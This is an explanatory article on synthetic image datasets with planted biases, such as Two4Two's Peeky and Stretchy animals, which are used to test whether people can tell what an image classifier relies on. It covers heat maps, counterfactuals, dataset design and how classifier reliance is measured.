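# Synthetic image datasets with known biases for testing whether people can tell what a classifier relies on

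## What the test measures and why it needs specially made images

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into classes, such as cats and dogs, after training on many pictures that people have labelled. It can reach high accuracy by using something its makers never intended, such as the grass behind the dogs. A small body of research tests whether people can detect this, with or without software that explains the classifier. The experimenters make the images themselves so that they can control every visible property and establish what the classifier uses before any participant sees it.

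Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, trained a classifier on pictures of two invented animals, Peeky and Stretchy. Each animal has a spine of four blocks and, at either end, a pair of legs made of two more blocks. The animals are defined by the position of one pair of legs, which is tucked in towards the middle of the body on a Peeky and reaches outwards on a Stretchy. Among animals whose legs were somewhere in between, the researchers made Stretchies more often red and Peekies more often blue, so the classifier came to use colour as a second clue even though it is not part of the definition. The classifier labelled 96.7% of new pictures correctly, and that accuracy does not reveal its reliance on colour. Participants have to work out that it uses the legs and the animal's colour, but not the background colour, which also runs from red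 to blue.

An attribute is a property of the image that the experimenter can set, such as leg position or background colour. For each image, the classifier computes a raw score called the logit. Its sign gives the predicted class, and its distance from 0 shows how certain the prediction is. If positive logits stand for Stretchy, a logit of 0 corresponds to a 50% probability of Stretchy and a logit of 2 to about 88%, using the formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−logit)).

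A spurious correlation is a link in the data between the class and a property that is irrelevant to the intended task. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) illustrates this with photographs of landbirds and waterbirds. Waterbirds mostly appear in front of water, so a classifier can do well by looking at the background, but it then fails on a landbird at the seaside. This link exists in the world, but others come from how someone collected the pictures, as when only the waterbird photographs carry a photographer's signature. Standard training does nothing to discourage either kind, because it rewards correct labels regardless of how the classifier reaches them. Test pictures from the same collection usually contain the same link, so a classifier that relies on it still scores well. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut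 Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) lists cases from practice, including a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner and a pneumonia detector that used hospital-specific markers on chest X-rays.

When an experimenter deliberately puts such a link into the training images, it is called a planted bias. The classifier may or may not use it. Reliance is how much the classifier's output changes when one attribute changes and everything else stays fixed. To measure it, the experimenter renders the same animal twice, for example once in blue and once in red, and compares the two logits. Reliance depends on the network's design, the training procedure and even the random numbers from which training starts, as Sixt and colleagues point out, so nobody can determine it from the training images alone. The experimenter measures reliance for every attribute to make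 the answer key, which lists the attributes that are relevant to this particular classifier and those that are not. In the bias-discovery task, participants judge whether each attribute is relevant.

### What a participant may see

The simplest aid is a set of pictures shown with the classifier's predictions. Sixt and colleagues arranged 50 pictures in five columns by logit, from "very certain" for one animal through "unsure" to "very certain" for the other. Viewers can scan this prediction grid for whatever changes from column to column. The grid is the baseline for explanation methods, which do not always beat it.

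A saliency map, or heat map, highlights the pixels that a method identifies as responsible for a prediction. In an example from *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020), the map for a correctly recognised train highlights the rails beneath it, which suggests that the classifier has learned to look for rails. But a map can only show locations, and a general property such as colour or contrast isn't tied to a location. The same study asked people which features they thought a classifier was sensitive to. Features that a map can highlight, such as legs or outlines, made up 84% of those named by people who saw maps and 55% of those named by people who didn't. Maps evidently influence which features people consider, which is a drawback if the classifier depends on colour.

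Concept explanations show patterns that recur across many pictures. Software searches the network's internal activity for these patterns and displays each one as a row of example images with the matching regions highlighted. For a classifier that recognises zebras, one row might show stripes. Patterns found automatically have no names, so the viewer has to guess what the examples in a row have in common.

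A counterfactual is an altered version of a picture that changes the classifier's output. Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026) give the usual requirements in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*: the prediction must change, the alteration must be as small as possible, and the result must look realistic. The last requirement exists because changes too faint to see can also flip a classifier, and a viewer learns nothing from those. For the two animals, a counterfactual might be a row of pictures in which a blue Peeky's legs move outwards while its body turns red. Whatever changes along the row should be what the classifier uses, provided the method leaves everything else alone.

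### From husky and wolf to a known answer

The best-known early attempt to test people this way used photographs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which explains a single prediction by fitting a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around it. For a photograph, LIME shows the image patches that counted most. To see whether such explanations lead to insight, they deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 hand-picked photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

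Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning first saw ten predictions without explanations. Eight were correct, but the classifier labeled one husky in snow a wolf and one wolf without snow a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same ten pictures with LIME's explanations and answered again. The number of students who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow or the background rose from 12 to 25.

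It is unclear how much of this striking change came from the explanations, because the same people answered twice about the same ten pictures and no comparison group looked a second time without explanations. Trust is also a doubtful measure of whether people discovered the bias, since in pilot studies by Sixt and colleagues, people judged a classifier fit for use even when they knew it was biased. Alqaraawi and colleagues objected that the snow was an obvious bias in a very simple classifier, so the result might not carry over to harder cases.

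*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) addressed part of this problem. It returned to huskies and wolves with a separate group of people for each condition, including one group without explanations and one with a heat map that carried no information about the classifier. After a training phase, participants guessed what the classifier would output for new images, a task called forward prediction. By the third and last session, they guessed right 62.9% of the time without explanations, 61.4% with uninformative maps, and 84.1% when trained with Grad-CAM, a widely used heat-map method. So explanations can help with this bias, and the benefit is more than the effect of a second look. However, participants still did not have to say which properties the classifier used.

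Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, complained that the field judged interpretability largely by a "you'll know it when you see it" standard. They described experiments that could replace it, from doctors making real diagnoses to lay people doing simplified tasks. Such experiments remain rare. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a literature database for papers on explainable AI and could identify only 128 of 18,254 (0.7%) that tested a method on people. The search relied on keywords and surely missed some, but even a tenfold undercount would leave the share at 7%.

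Cost is one reason for the neglect. In *Two4Two*, Schuessler, Weiß and Sixt (2021) named another, the lack of suitable images, and supplied a program that generates the Peeky and Stretchy images. They argued that to test whether people can discover what a classifier uses, the experimenter needs to know the right answer and control each candidate property independently.

### Why ordinary photographs make a poor test

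With photographs, nobody knows for certain what the classifier uses. If a bird species appears in the training pictures only among trees, the classifier may be using the trees, so a correct explanation of "bird" would not necessarily point at the bird. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) calls the true explanation on real-world data "fundamentally ill-defined" because it depends on what the trained network happens to do, which is what we are trying to find out. The correct answer was slightly uncertain even for the husky classifier, whose makers chose the bias themselves. They inferred its rule from its behaviour on 60 photographs, and the rule they reported covers both snow and light backgrounds, so a student who answered "brightness" may have been closer to the truth than one who answered "snow".

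It is hard to test a classifier by changing one property of a photograph, because editing software tends to also change other properties that occur with it in the world. Oueslati and colleagues built an editor on a collection of celebrity portraits. When they used it to turn a woman's face into a man's, it kept the long hair, which some men in the collection also have, but removed the make-up. If a classifier's output changes after such an edit, either the face or the make-up could be the cause. The same editor almost never added a beard to a woman's face, because the combination is so rare in the collection. A rival method did add beards, but left visible artefacts. Outdoor scenes pose a similar problem. In *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026), one attempt to change only the weather in an aerial picture also altered the positions and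 colours of the cars. An image generator that draws each picture from a list of settings avoids this problem, because the experimenter can change one setting and render the scene again.

Participants also bring their own ideas to the test. Alqaraawi and colleagues asked people to predict whether a classifier would recognise cats and horses in photographs, and to name the features it was sensitive to. Some answers mentioned leashes and saddles. Schuessler and colleagues later noted that some participants had reasoned about specific horse-riding equipment, a sign that they knew more about the subject than others. Someone who names the saddle may have learned this from the explanation or may already know that horses often wear saddles, and researchers can't tell which from the score. Expectations can also lead people to reject a correct explanation. Domeniconi and colleagues imagine a tumour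 detector trained on X-rays in which every tumour image has a small cross at the bottom. A heat map that highlights the cross would be correct, but a viewer who expected it to highlight the tumour would call it a bad map. Medical images are also meaningful only to experts, who are hard to recruit. Nobody has prior views on how to recognise a Stretchy, and participants can learn to do it in a few minutes.

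### Scoring people and scoring heat maps

Artificial images with a known answer also serve another kind of test, one that involves no participants. Here a computer compares a heat map with a mask, a stencil that marks the pixels the classifier ought to need. Domeniconi and colleagues placed coloured circles, squares and triangles on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books, drew the backgrounds for all classes from the same pool so that they could not help, and measured how closely each map matched the outline of the shape. The test collection *XAI-Units* (2025) uses a simpler score, the share of a map's total weight that falls inside the mask:

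share = (sum of |aᵢ| over pixels inside the mask) / (sum of |aᵢ| over all pixels)

where aᵢ is the importance that the map gives to pixel i. A map that puts three quarters of its weight on the shape scores 0.75. Such tests are cheap, and they allow researchers to compare dozens of methods on equal terms.

However, they measure the map, and a good map may not show viewers what the classifier relies on. Several attributes can occupy the same pixels. A map that highlights the whole body of a Stretchy lies entirely inside the mask and gets full marks, but the viewer cannot tell from it whether the classifier uses the colour of the blocks or their shape. People may also fail to draw the right conclusion from a perfectly placed map. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this directly with 200 participants in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*. They used curves instead of pictures so that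 visual intuition could not help. They also set the rule for a simulated classifier, which based its decisions on a peak or a valley at a certain spot on the curve. Highlights covered that spot fully or were shifted so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of the highlighted stretch was correct. Participants then predicted the classifier's decisions, which they could expect to get right 50% of the time by guessing.

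With fully correct highlights they averaged 69%, and only 14 of the 51 people in that group could say what pattern the classifier used. Accuracy fell to 54% when the highlights were 70% correct. Reducing correctness further to 55% made no meaningful difference, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. A map with a higher correctness score therefore improves people's understanding only some of the time. The study used curves and a simulated classifier, so the percentages may not hold for images, but the result is a reason to ask people directly what a classifier relies on, as the bias-discovery task does.

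### The procedure

A complete test runs as follows:

1. Build a generator that can set every attribute of an image separately.
2. Plant a bias by linking one or more attributes to the class in the training images, and leave other attributes unlinked.
3. Train a classifier, measure its reliance on each attribute, and write the answer key.
4. Teach participants to recognise the classes, and show each group either the prediction grid or one kind of explanation.
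5. Ask them which attributes the classifier relies on, score their answers against the key, and compare the groups.

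## Making images whose every attribute can be set

Researchers have made images with known biases in three main ways. They paste an object from one photograph onto another background, add an artefact such as a coloured square to a photograph, or have a graphics program draw the whole scene from a list of settings. For a study with people, it matters how many attributes the experimenter can set independently and how much participants can guess from the pictures alone.

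### Pasting objects onto new backgrounds

*Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang and Kim, 2019) introduced an image dataset called BAM. Yang and Kim cut out ten kinds of object, such as dogs, birds and backpacks, and pasted them at random spots into photographs of ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms, corn fields and bamboo forests. Every kind of object appears in every kind of scene 1,000 times, so object and scene are unrelated across the 100,000 images.

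To create a bias, Yang and Kim pasted a dog into every bamboo forest photograph used to train their scene classifiers. When no other kind of scene contained dogs, the classifier recognised 97% of bamboo forests with the dog and only 78% without it. When at least seven of the ten kinds of scene had dogs, removing the dog changed the recognition rate by two percentage points at most. Yang and Kim could remove the dog by going back to the original photograph, whereas editing software would have had to make up the background behind it.

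Yang and Kim built BAM to test heat maps by computer, as a cheap check before anyone pays for a study with people. BAM's pictures would cause problems in such a study. Dogs don't normally appear in bamboo forests, so viewers can see that somebody chose the background and will suspect that it matters. Sixt and colleagues rejected BAM for this reason. A participant who answers "background" may be right without having learned anything from the explanation. The group with no explanation then scores well too, which leaves little room for any method to do better. If the classifier in fact ignores the background, the same suspicion produces wrong answers in every group. Schuessler and colleagues added that an odd combination may confuse people, and that pasting loses the natural look that is the main advantage of photographs. Neither paper reports an experiment on this, but the concern is plausible.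 Some backgrounds are less odd than others. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) gave each breed of dog its own background for a study with people, including bamboo for Yorkshire Terriers and blue sky for Chihuahuas, and few viewers would find the sky suspicious.

Planting two biases at once is harder. A dog cut out of a photograph comes with its coat, pose and lighting already fixed. If the object defines the class, the experimenter can still choose the scene and the object's size and position, but not its colour or posture. Making dogs mostly brown and cats mostly grey would require many cut-outs of both animals in both colours. Choosing brown dogs also favours certain breeds, so the classifier might learn ear shape or fur length instead of colour, and nobody could say with confidence which attribute it relied on.

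Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, avoid part of this problem by adding cues that do not come from the photographs. They pasted small grey pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST onto small colour photographs from CIFAR-10, resizing and rotating each garment at random. They then signalled the garment's class with one of three cues: a coloured square in the upper-left corner, a type of background, or a tint over the whole picture. The cue matches the garment in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images, compared with 10% by chance.

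The tint is the most interesting cue for testing explanations because it has no location that a heat map could highlight. It also can't be cut away, since it covers both the garment and the background. Each version of the set contains only one cue, although a researcher could easily combine a square with a tint. Participants would still see sandals on top of frogs and ships, and would probably suspect the background here too.

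### Stamping an artefact on a real image

Stamping adds an artefact to an existing photograph. In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025), the researchers put a copyright tag on portraits of celebrities, so they knew exactly where the unwanted clue was. Studies with people have also used planted signals. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), for example, 200 participants judged the reliability of a dog-breed classifier. Stamped images look mostly natural, and the experimenter has each photograph with and without the artefact, so any difference in the classifier's output must come from the artefact.

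Adding an artefact such as a tag or square to photographs lets the experimenter know for certain only whether the classifier relies on that artefact, because the rest of each photograph remains uncontrolled. Suppose a participant says that a dog classifier uses the tag and the shape of the ears. The experimenter can mark the tag as correct but doesn't know about the ears. This makes false alarms hard to count, unless the questions include a second artefact that never appeared in training. Heat maps also work unusually well for a tag or square because it occupies its own spot in the image, so success with tags is little evidence that people could detect reliance on colour or posture.

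An artefact can also cover the whole picture. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) blended a different texture into the CIFAR-10 photographs of each class in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*. They varied the strength of the overlay from 0.15 to 0.50. Even at the weakest setting, simple classifiers built on existing networks chose by texture more often when the texture had been a more reliable clue in training. A study with people could usefully vary the strength to make a bias harder to see while the classifier still uses it. Removing the object was harder than removing the texture. CIFAR-10 doesn't include outlines of its objects, so Park and colleagues could only blur and fade the photograph and mix 10% of it with 90% texture.

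Artefacts can also be stamped onto artificial pictures, which lets the experimenter control the underlying picture as well as the artefact. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, added a small square, a vertical stripe or noise to pictures of simple shapes.

### Rendering the whole scene

The shapes came partly from dSprites, a set of white squares, ellipses and hearts on a black background. It has 737,280 images of 64 by 64 pixels, one for every combination of 3 shapes, 6 sizes, 40 rotations and 32 positions in each direction, according to *Is Disentanglement all you need?* (2021). Since every combination exists, a researcher can plant a bias by choosing which images to train on. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) did this to control how strongly a second property was linked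 to shape.

Anyone can learn these classes in seconds, but dSprites has few attributes to ask about. It has no colour or background, so *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) introduced versions with coloured shapes, noisy backgrounds and backgrounds cut from Munch's painting *The Scream*. dSprites also has no shapes between a heart and a square, so the shape always settles the class, and a classifier that has learned the shapes doesn't need a second clue.

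*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) uses richer scenes, in which a program places 3 to 10 solid objects on a grey surface. Each object has one of 8 colours, 2 materials, 2 sizes and 3 shapes. The network answers questions about the scene, such as what colour a particular object is. For each of about 140,000 questions, the program marks the pixels of the objects that matter, and a computer compares those pixels with a heat map. The grey surface is the same everywhere and carries no information, so a map that highlights it is wrong.

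People can work with scenes of this type, and *The Illusion of Competence* (2024) describes a study of how a question-answering system's explanations affect users' ideas about it. But CLEVR-XAI has no planted bias to discover, because Arras and colleagues worked to keep out the misleading clues that a bias-discovery task needs.

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) contains rendered images of 50 invented bird species, picked at random from the 2,592 possible combinations of 4 beaks, 3 pairs of eyes, 4 pairs of feet, 9 tails and 6 pairs of wings. The program varies the light and the viewpoint and scatters objects in the background. It can also draw the same bird without its beak, and comparing the classifier's output on the two images shows how much it relies on the beak. The training images include birds with missing parts, because a classifier trained only on whole birds might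 respond unpredictably to a beakless one. Hesse and colleagues also tried textured birds on real backgrounds, but the networks learned to ignore the extra detail and the measurements hardly changed, so they kept the simpler pictures.

A human expert named 97.4% of the test birds correctly, which shows that people can tell the species apart, but 50 combinations of five parts are a lot to teach someone recruited for an online study. The attributes are also limited, because an experimenter can swap one beak for another but cannot gradually change a beak's colour while keeping its shape. Since the beak and tail are in different places, a heat map can highlight one or the other, which makes the task easier for heat maps than many real tasks.

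*FunnyNodules* (Gallée, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) is a set with gradual attributes, inspired by medical images. It contains drawings of grey blobs that resemble lung nodules, the small spots that radiologists look for on chest scans. The user sets six attributes: roundness, spikiness, sharpness of the edge, size, brightness, and whether there is a textured area inside. The class is a score from 1 to 5, set by a rule that the user can rewrite. In the standard rule, an oval outline raises the score by 2 if the nodule has no textured area and lowers it by 2 if it has one. The networks that Gallée and colleagues tested learned the effect of an oval outline only for nodules without a textured area, so an answer key taken from the rule would have been wrong about what those networks relied on.

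### Inside Two4Two

Schuessler and colleagues designed Two4Two specifically for studies with people. The name describes the animal's eight blocks: two for one pair of legs, four for the spine and two for the other pair. (In their 2021 paper, Peeky is spelled "Peaky" and the legs are "arms".) One pair of legs always stretches outwards. The other pair slides along the spine, and its position is a number from 0 (tucked in) to 1 (stretched out). At 0.5, these legs are level with the last block of the spine.

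In the images for the 2022 study by Sixt and colleagues, a Peeky's leg position is at most 0.52 and a Stretchy's is at least 0.48. Between these values both animals are equally common, so a classifier cannot tell them apart by their legs and benefits from using other clues. About 8% of the images fall in this overlap if leg positions are spread evenly over each animal's range. The generator can vary nine other attributes.

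| Attribute | Range | Spread in the 2022 study |
|---|---|---|
| Legs' position | 0 to 1 | Even, with an overlap from 0.48 to 0.52 |
| Animal colour | 0 to 1, between red and blue | Linked to the class |
| Block shape | 0 to 1, between cube and sphere | Linked to the class |
| Background colour | 0.05 to 0.95, between red and blue | Even |
| Position in the picture, X and Y | −0.8 to 0 each | Even |
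| Rotation: yaw | 0° to 360° | Even |
| Rotation: roll | −45° to 45° | Tightly clustered around 0° |
| Rotation: pitch | −30° to 30° | Clustered around 0° |
| Bending of the spine | −18° to 18° | Clustered around 0° |

A component called the sampler draws a random value for each attribute. The program passes these values to Blender, a 3D graphics package, which renders the picture and a mask of the animal's pixels. To introduce a bias, the researcher edits the sampler so that one attribute follows a different rule for each animal. In Schuessler and colleagues' example, the yaw angle lies between −45° and 0° for a Peeky and between 0° and 45° for a Stretchy. The edit takes a few lines of code and does not change the other attributes. Rules can also depend on each other, so that colour, for example, is a clue only when the animal has turned past a certain angle.

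Researchers can start without rendering anything, because the program's guide, *two4two Image Dataset Generator*, offers 300,000 finished images with a file listing each one's settings. They can filter these by colour or background to build a biased set, as with dSprites. The guide also shows that a Peeky with its legs shifted all the way out is identical to an unshifted Stretchy. The two classes are the ends of a single scale, so researchers can make them as easy or as hard to separate as the study requires.

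### What the design is for

Sixt and colleagues wanted people to become experts within a few minutes of training. They also wanted the images to be able to contain several hard-to-find biases and to challenge existing explanation methods.

The animals meet the first aim because there are only two, and a few examples are enough to teach the single attribute that separates them.

Schuessler and colleagues checked the second aim with 30 people who had academic degrees and basic mathematical training. Colour and rotation were the planted biases in this early version. The participants saw a grid of 150 pictures sorted by the classifier's score and rated how plausible it was that the classifier used each of several patterns. The legs' position was rated plausible by 83%, colour by 43% and rotation by 47%, while 83% correctly rejected the background. With so few people, the figures for colour and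 rotation could easily be 18 percentage points too high or too low. Even so, both biases seem to be about hard enough to detect for the dataset to be useful. If nearly everyone finds a bias in the grid alone, an explanation has nothing to add, and if nobody ever finds it, even with an explanation, researchers can't use the study to tell good explanations from bad ones.

The biases are hard to see partly because the attributes vary gradually. Unlike a stamped square, which is either there or not, a purplish animal with slightly rounded blocks doesn't stand out. The animal and the background also both range from red to blue, so a participant who notices that colour matters still has to work out whether it is the animal's colour or the background's.

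### Attributes that share the same pixels

In Two4Two, it is hard to tell from a heat map whether a classifier uses colour or block shape, because both occupy the animal's body and a correct map highlights the body either way. A map can still separate the animal from the background, so it would be of some use for telling whether the classifier uses the animal's colour or the background's.

A very sharp map might reveal more, because rounding a cube changes its corners and edges most, while a new colour changes the whole surface. But many maps are too coarse to show this difference. Domeniconi and colleagues explain that a common family of methods uses the last layers of the network, where a picture of 224 by 224 pixels has shrunk to a grid of 7 by 7 or 14 by 14 cells. Each cell covers a square 32 or 16 pixels wide, so an edge blurs into the surface beside it.

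Image sets from other groups have the same limit. In CLEVR-XAI, a question about an object's colour and one about its material have the same correct mask, the pixels of that object. Gallée and colleagues assume that the whole nodule matters for both size and brightness, so the ideal maps for these two attributes are identical. Sixt and colleagues mention race and gender, which also overlap in photographs of real faces. A heat map that highlights the face cannot show which of the two a classifier uses.

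### Attributes that depend on distant parts

The legs' position causes a different difficulty, because it is a relation between two parts of the animal. Some networks read an image in small patches. They give each patch a score and add up the scores:

total = s(patch 1) + s(patch 2) + … + s(patch n)

Networks called BagNets, as Hesse and colleagues describe them, roughly speaking, score each patch of an image separately and add up the scores. Their appeal is that each patch's score explains its contribution to the total. If every patch is just large enough for one block, a Peeky and a Stretchy produce the same eight patches, because they consist of the same eight blocks in different arrangements. Their totals are then equal whatever scores the network assigns, so it cannot tell the animals apart. The position of a patch within the picture doesn't help either, since the animal can be anywhere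 and face any way.

How serious the problem is depends on patch size, since a patch-based network might succeed if a patch were large enough to show a leg together with the end of the spine. An explanation that compares single patches with stored examples also has trouble, because a leg looks the same on either animal. A heat map can highlight both the leg and the spine, but it doesn't show that the distance between them is what counts.

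Sixt and colleagues argued both points from the geometry of the images. Their study did not include heat maps or patch-based networks, so we don't know how badly these would do with real participants.

### Choosing or building a generator

A researcher who needs images for a bias-discovery task can go through these points:

1. **Every attribute in the questionnaire must be separately adjustable.** Render one image twice with a single setting changed, and compare the pictures. Keep the random seed the same, as Gallée and colleagues do, so that noise and other chance details don't change as well.
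2. **The classes should be new and quick to learn.** Two classes with one defining attribute are enough.
3. **The defining attribute should sometimes be unclear.** Otherwise the classifier may never need the planted bias.
4. **There should be room for at least two biases and some harmless attributes.** The harmless ones should look as suspicious as the biased ones, like a background that shares the animal's colours.
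5. **At least two attributes should occupy the same pixels.** If they all have their own place, the test favours heat maps.
6. **The program should save the settings and a mask for each image.** The same pictures can then serve for tests by computer.
7. **A small group should try the task with the plain grid first.** If nearly everyone finds the bias, make it weaker.

Software that generates or edits realistic pictures on request often fails the first point, so someone has to check its output. *SUB* (2025), which presents 38,400 generated bird images, had people inspect 40 pictures per attribute and dropped any attribute that was clearly right in fewer than 90% of them. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) discarded 130 of 3,063 edited pairs.

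Most of the synthetic sets from 2025 and 2026 are, in their present form, suitable only for scoring by computer. Some take people too long to learn. The set in *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (2026) has 16 visual patterns and two rules per class, each involving eight of the patterns. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) turns the FunnyBirds into black-and-white silhouettes, which leaves 47 species to memorise and no colours to ask about. The shapes that Domeniconi and colleagues placed on *Where's Waldo?* scenes are easy to learn, but their colour, size and background are random, so there is no bias to find.

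The clothing images by Dembinsky and colleagues and the texture overlays by Park and colleagues contain only one bias at a time, on familiar objects. The "Square" set in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* has four adjustable properties, and its single planted bias links the brightness of a square in front to that of a square behind it. FunnyNodules would need the least work. Its attributes are gradual and some of them share pixels, so a researcher could reduce the five classes to two, define them by one attribute and link a second to the class.

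## Planting a bias and checking that the classifier uses it

A good generator makes it easy to link a second attribute to the class, but a classifier trained on the images may not use that link. If the intended attribute is always clear, the second one doesn't improve the classifier's predictions. The experimenter therefore leaves the intended attribute unclear in some images, so that the planted bias helps the classifier label those images.

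### Why some animals must be ambiguous

In Two4Two, animals with leg positions from 0.48 to 0.52 are ambiguous, and colour helps to classify them. Sixt and colleagues note that people also find these animals hard to tell apart by their legs. Schuessler and colleagues treat the width of the overlap as a difficulty setting. A wider overlap makes the task harder, which makes it more certain that the classifier will use any bias that predicts the class.

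A short calculation shows how much colour is worth. It does not come from either paper, and it assumes that leg positions follow an even spread over each animal's range. Each range is 0.52 wide and the overlap is 0.04 wide, so the ambiguous share of each class is

s = 0.04 / 0.52 ≈ 7.7%

A classifier that reads the legs perfectly gets all the clear animals right. If it also gets a fraction q of the ambiguous ones right, its accuracy is

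accuracy = 1 − s(1 − q)

A classifier that uses only the legs can only guess on the ambiguous animals, so q is 0.5 and the ceiling is about 96.2%. If colour indicates the right animal in 80% of the ambiguous cases, the ceiling rises to about 98.5%. Colour adds only 2.3 percentage points in this example, but training rewards even small gains.

The network in the 2022 study reached 96.7%, just above the ceiling for legs alone. This is weak evidence that it uses colour, because an accuracy measured on, say, 5,000 pictures can easily be half a percentage point off by chance, and the leg positions may not be evenly spread. The figure also isn't enough to work out how much colour contributes. A network that reads the legs perfectly and gets 57% of the ambiguous animals right would score 96.7%, but so would one that uses colour much better and sometimes misjudges an unambiguous one.

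Widening the overlap makes colour more useful to the classifier. If the overlap ran from 0.40 to 0.60, a third of the animals would be ambiguous, a classifier using only the legs could reach 83.3% accuracy, and the same colour rule would add 10 percentage points. But participants would see many animals whose legs don't reveal the class, and might doubt the definition they have just learned.

### Predictive and non-predictive biases

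The 2022 images contain two planted biases, which differ in the information they add to the legs' position. Let L be the legs' position, C the animal's colour and S the shape of its blocks. P(Stretchy | L) is the probability that an animal with legs at L is a Stretchy.

Colour is a predictive bias, which means that it tells the classifier something about the class that the legs do not:

P(Stretchy | L, C) ≠ P(Stretchy | L) for some values of L and C

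At L = 0.5, an animal has a 50% chance of being a Stretchy if we know only its legs. Under the invented 80% rule, the chance rises to 80% if we also know that the animal is red.

Block shape is a non-predictive bias. Animals with legs below 0.45 have mostly cubic blocks, and animals with legs above 0.55 have mostly round ones. Between those values every shape is equally likely for both classes. Shape therefore has a link to the class, but it adds nothing for someone who already knows the legs' position:

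P(Stretchy | S) ≠ P(Stretchy), but P(Stretchy | L, S) = P(Stretchy | L) for all L and S

Whatever its blocks look like, the animal is a Peeky at L = 0.3 and has even odds of being one at L = 0.5.

People looking through the images get almost the opposite impression. The link between colour and class is strongest in the narrow overlap and fades on either side, so colour is more evenly distributed than shape over the whole collection. Sixt and colleagues point out that this makes the colour bias harder to see. Someone who sorted the pictures by class would probably notice the round Stretchies first, although shape is the clue they wouldn't need if they could read the legs perfectly.

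However, the definition of a non-predictive bias assumes that a network can determine the legs' position perfectly, and no network can. It has to estimate the position from pixels, and the estimate will be poor when, say, the animal is facing the camera. In such a picture, round blocks are useful evidence that the legs are stretched out, so a classifier may well come to rely on a non-predictive bias.

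In other image sets, such as the clothing images by Dembinsky and colleagues and the textured images by Park and colleagues, the object alone determines the class, except for the occasional garment that is hard to recognise. All of the added cues are non-predictive by the strict definition, yet networks rely on them, sometimes almost exclusively.

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation that distinguishes how well a feature predicts the label from how easily a network can extract it, which they call availability. To vary these properties separately, they generated data with two features. The core feature gave the right class 90% of the time. The shortcut was no more reliable, but they could amplify it by multiplying its values.

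When both features were equally reliable, small neural networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they did so even when it was less reliable than the core feature. This tendency was stronger in deeper networks and almost absent in purely linear models.

Hermann and colleagues found the same thing with pictures. They showed ResNet-18, a widely used image network, a circle and a square whose colours each gave a clue to the class. The network relied more on the larger object's colour, even when the smaller object's colour predicted the class better. In Two4Two, colour covers the animal's whole body, whereas the legs' position shows only as a small distance between blocks. If availability works the same way there, a classifier should pick up colour easily but might not use a bias in something small or subtle, even if it predicts the class well.

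### Measuring reliance

Participants in a bias-discovery task answer questions about the model, so their answers must be scored against what the model uses, not just the bias planted in the images. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues distinguish two meanings of the "ground truth" of an explanation. One is what determines the label in the data, and the other is what influences the trained model's output, whether or not the model has learned the right relationship.

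Networks trained on the same biased images can differ greatly in how much they rely on the bias. Park and colleagues trained two small networks on handwritten digits filled with textures, then tested them on digits whose texture belonged to a different digit. When the texture had matched the digit in every image of the first training phase, one network recognised 48.0% of these test digits and the other only 3.2%. An answer key based only on the images would have been the same for both. The key can also change with the planted biases. Schuessler and colleagues did not plant a shape bias in 2021 and counted block shape as irrelevant.

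Removing a part and recording the change in the output works for a bird's beak, but an animal can't be without a colour. Sixt and colleagues instead give the attribute a new value:

1. Take an image x, and record the classifier's logit f(x).
2. Draw a new value for one attribute, keep all other settings, render the new image x′, and record f(x′).
3. Repeat this for many images, and then for every other attribute, including those with no link to the class.
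4. Compute the flip rate, the share of pairs in which f(x) and f(x′) have different signs, so that the predicted animal changes.
5. Compute the median logit change, the median of |f(x′) − f(x)| over all pairs.
6. Fit a straight line that predicts the logit change from the change in the attribute, and compute R², the share of the variation in logit changes that the line explains.

Suppose an animal turns from red to blue and its logit drops from 0.4 (a 60% probability of Stretchy) to −0.5 (38%). This pair counts as a flip, with a logit change of 0.9. R² is close to 1 if logits nearly always drop when animals turn bluer, and drop further the bluer they turn. It is close to 0 if logits rise as often as they drop.

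Sixt and colleagues published these results for their network:

| Attribute | Flip rate | Median logit change | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs' position | 41.7% | 2.493 | 0.933 |
| Animal colour | 7.1% | 0.886 | 0.751 |
| Block shape | 3.9% | 0.577 | 0.307 |
| Background colour | 2.6% | 0.523 | 0.006 |
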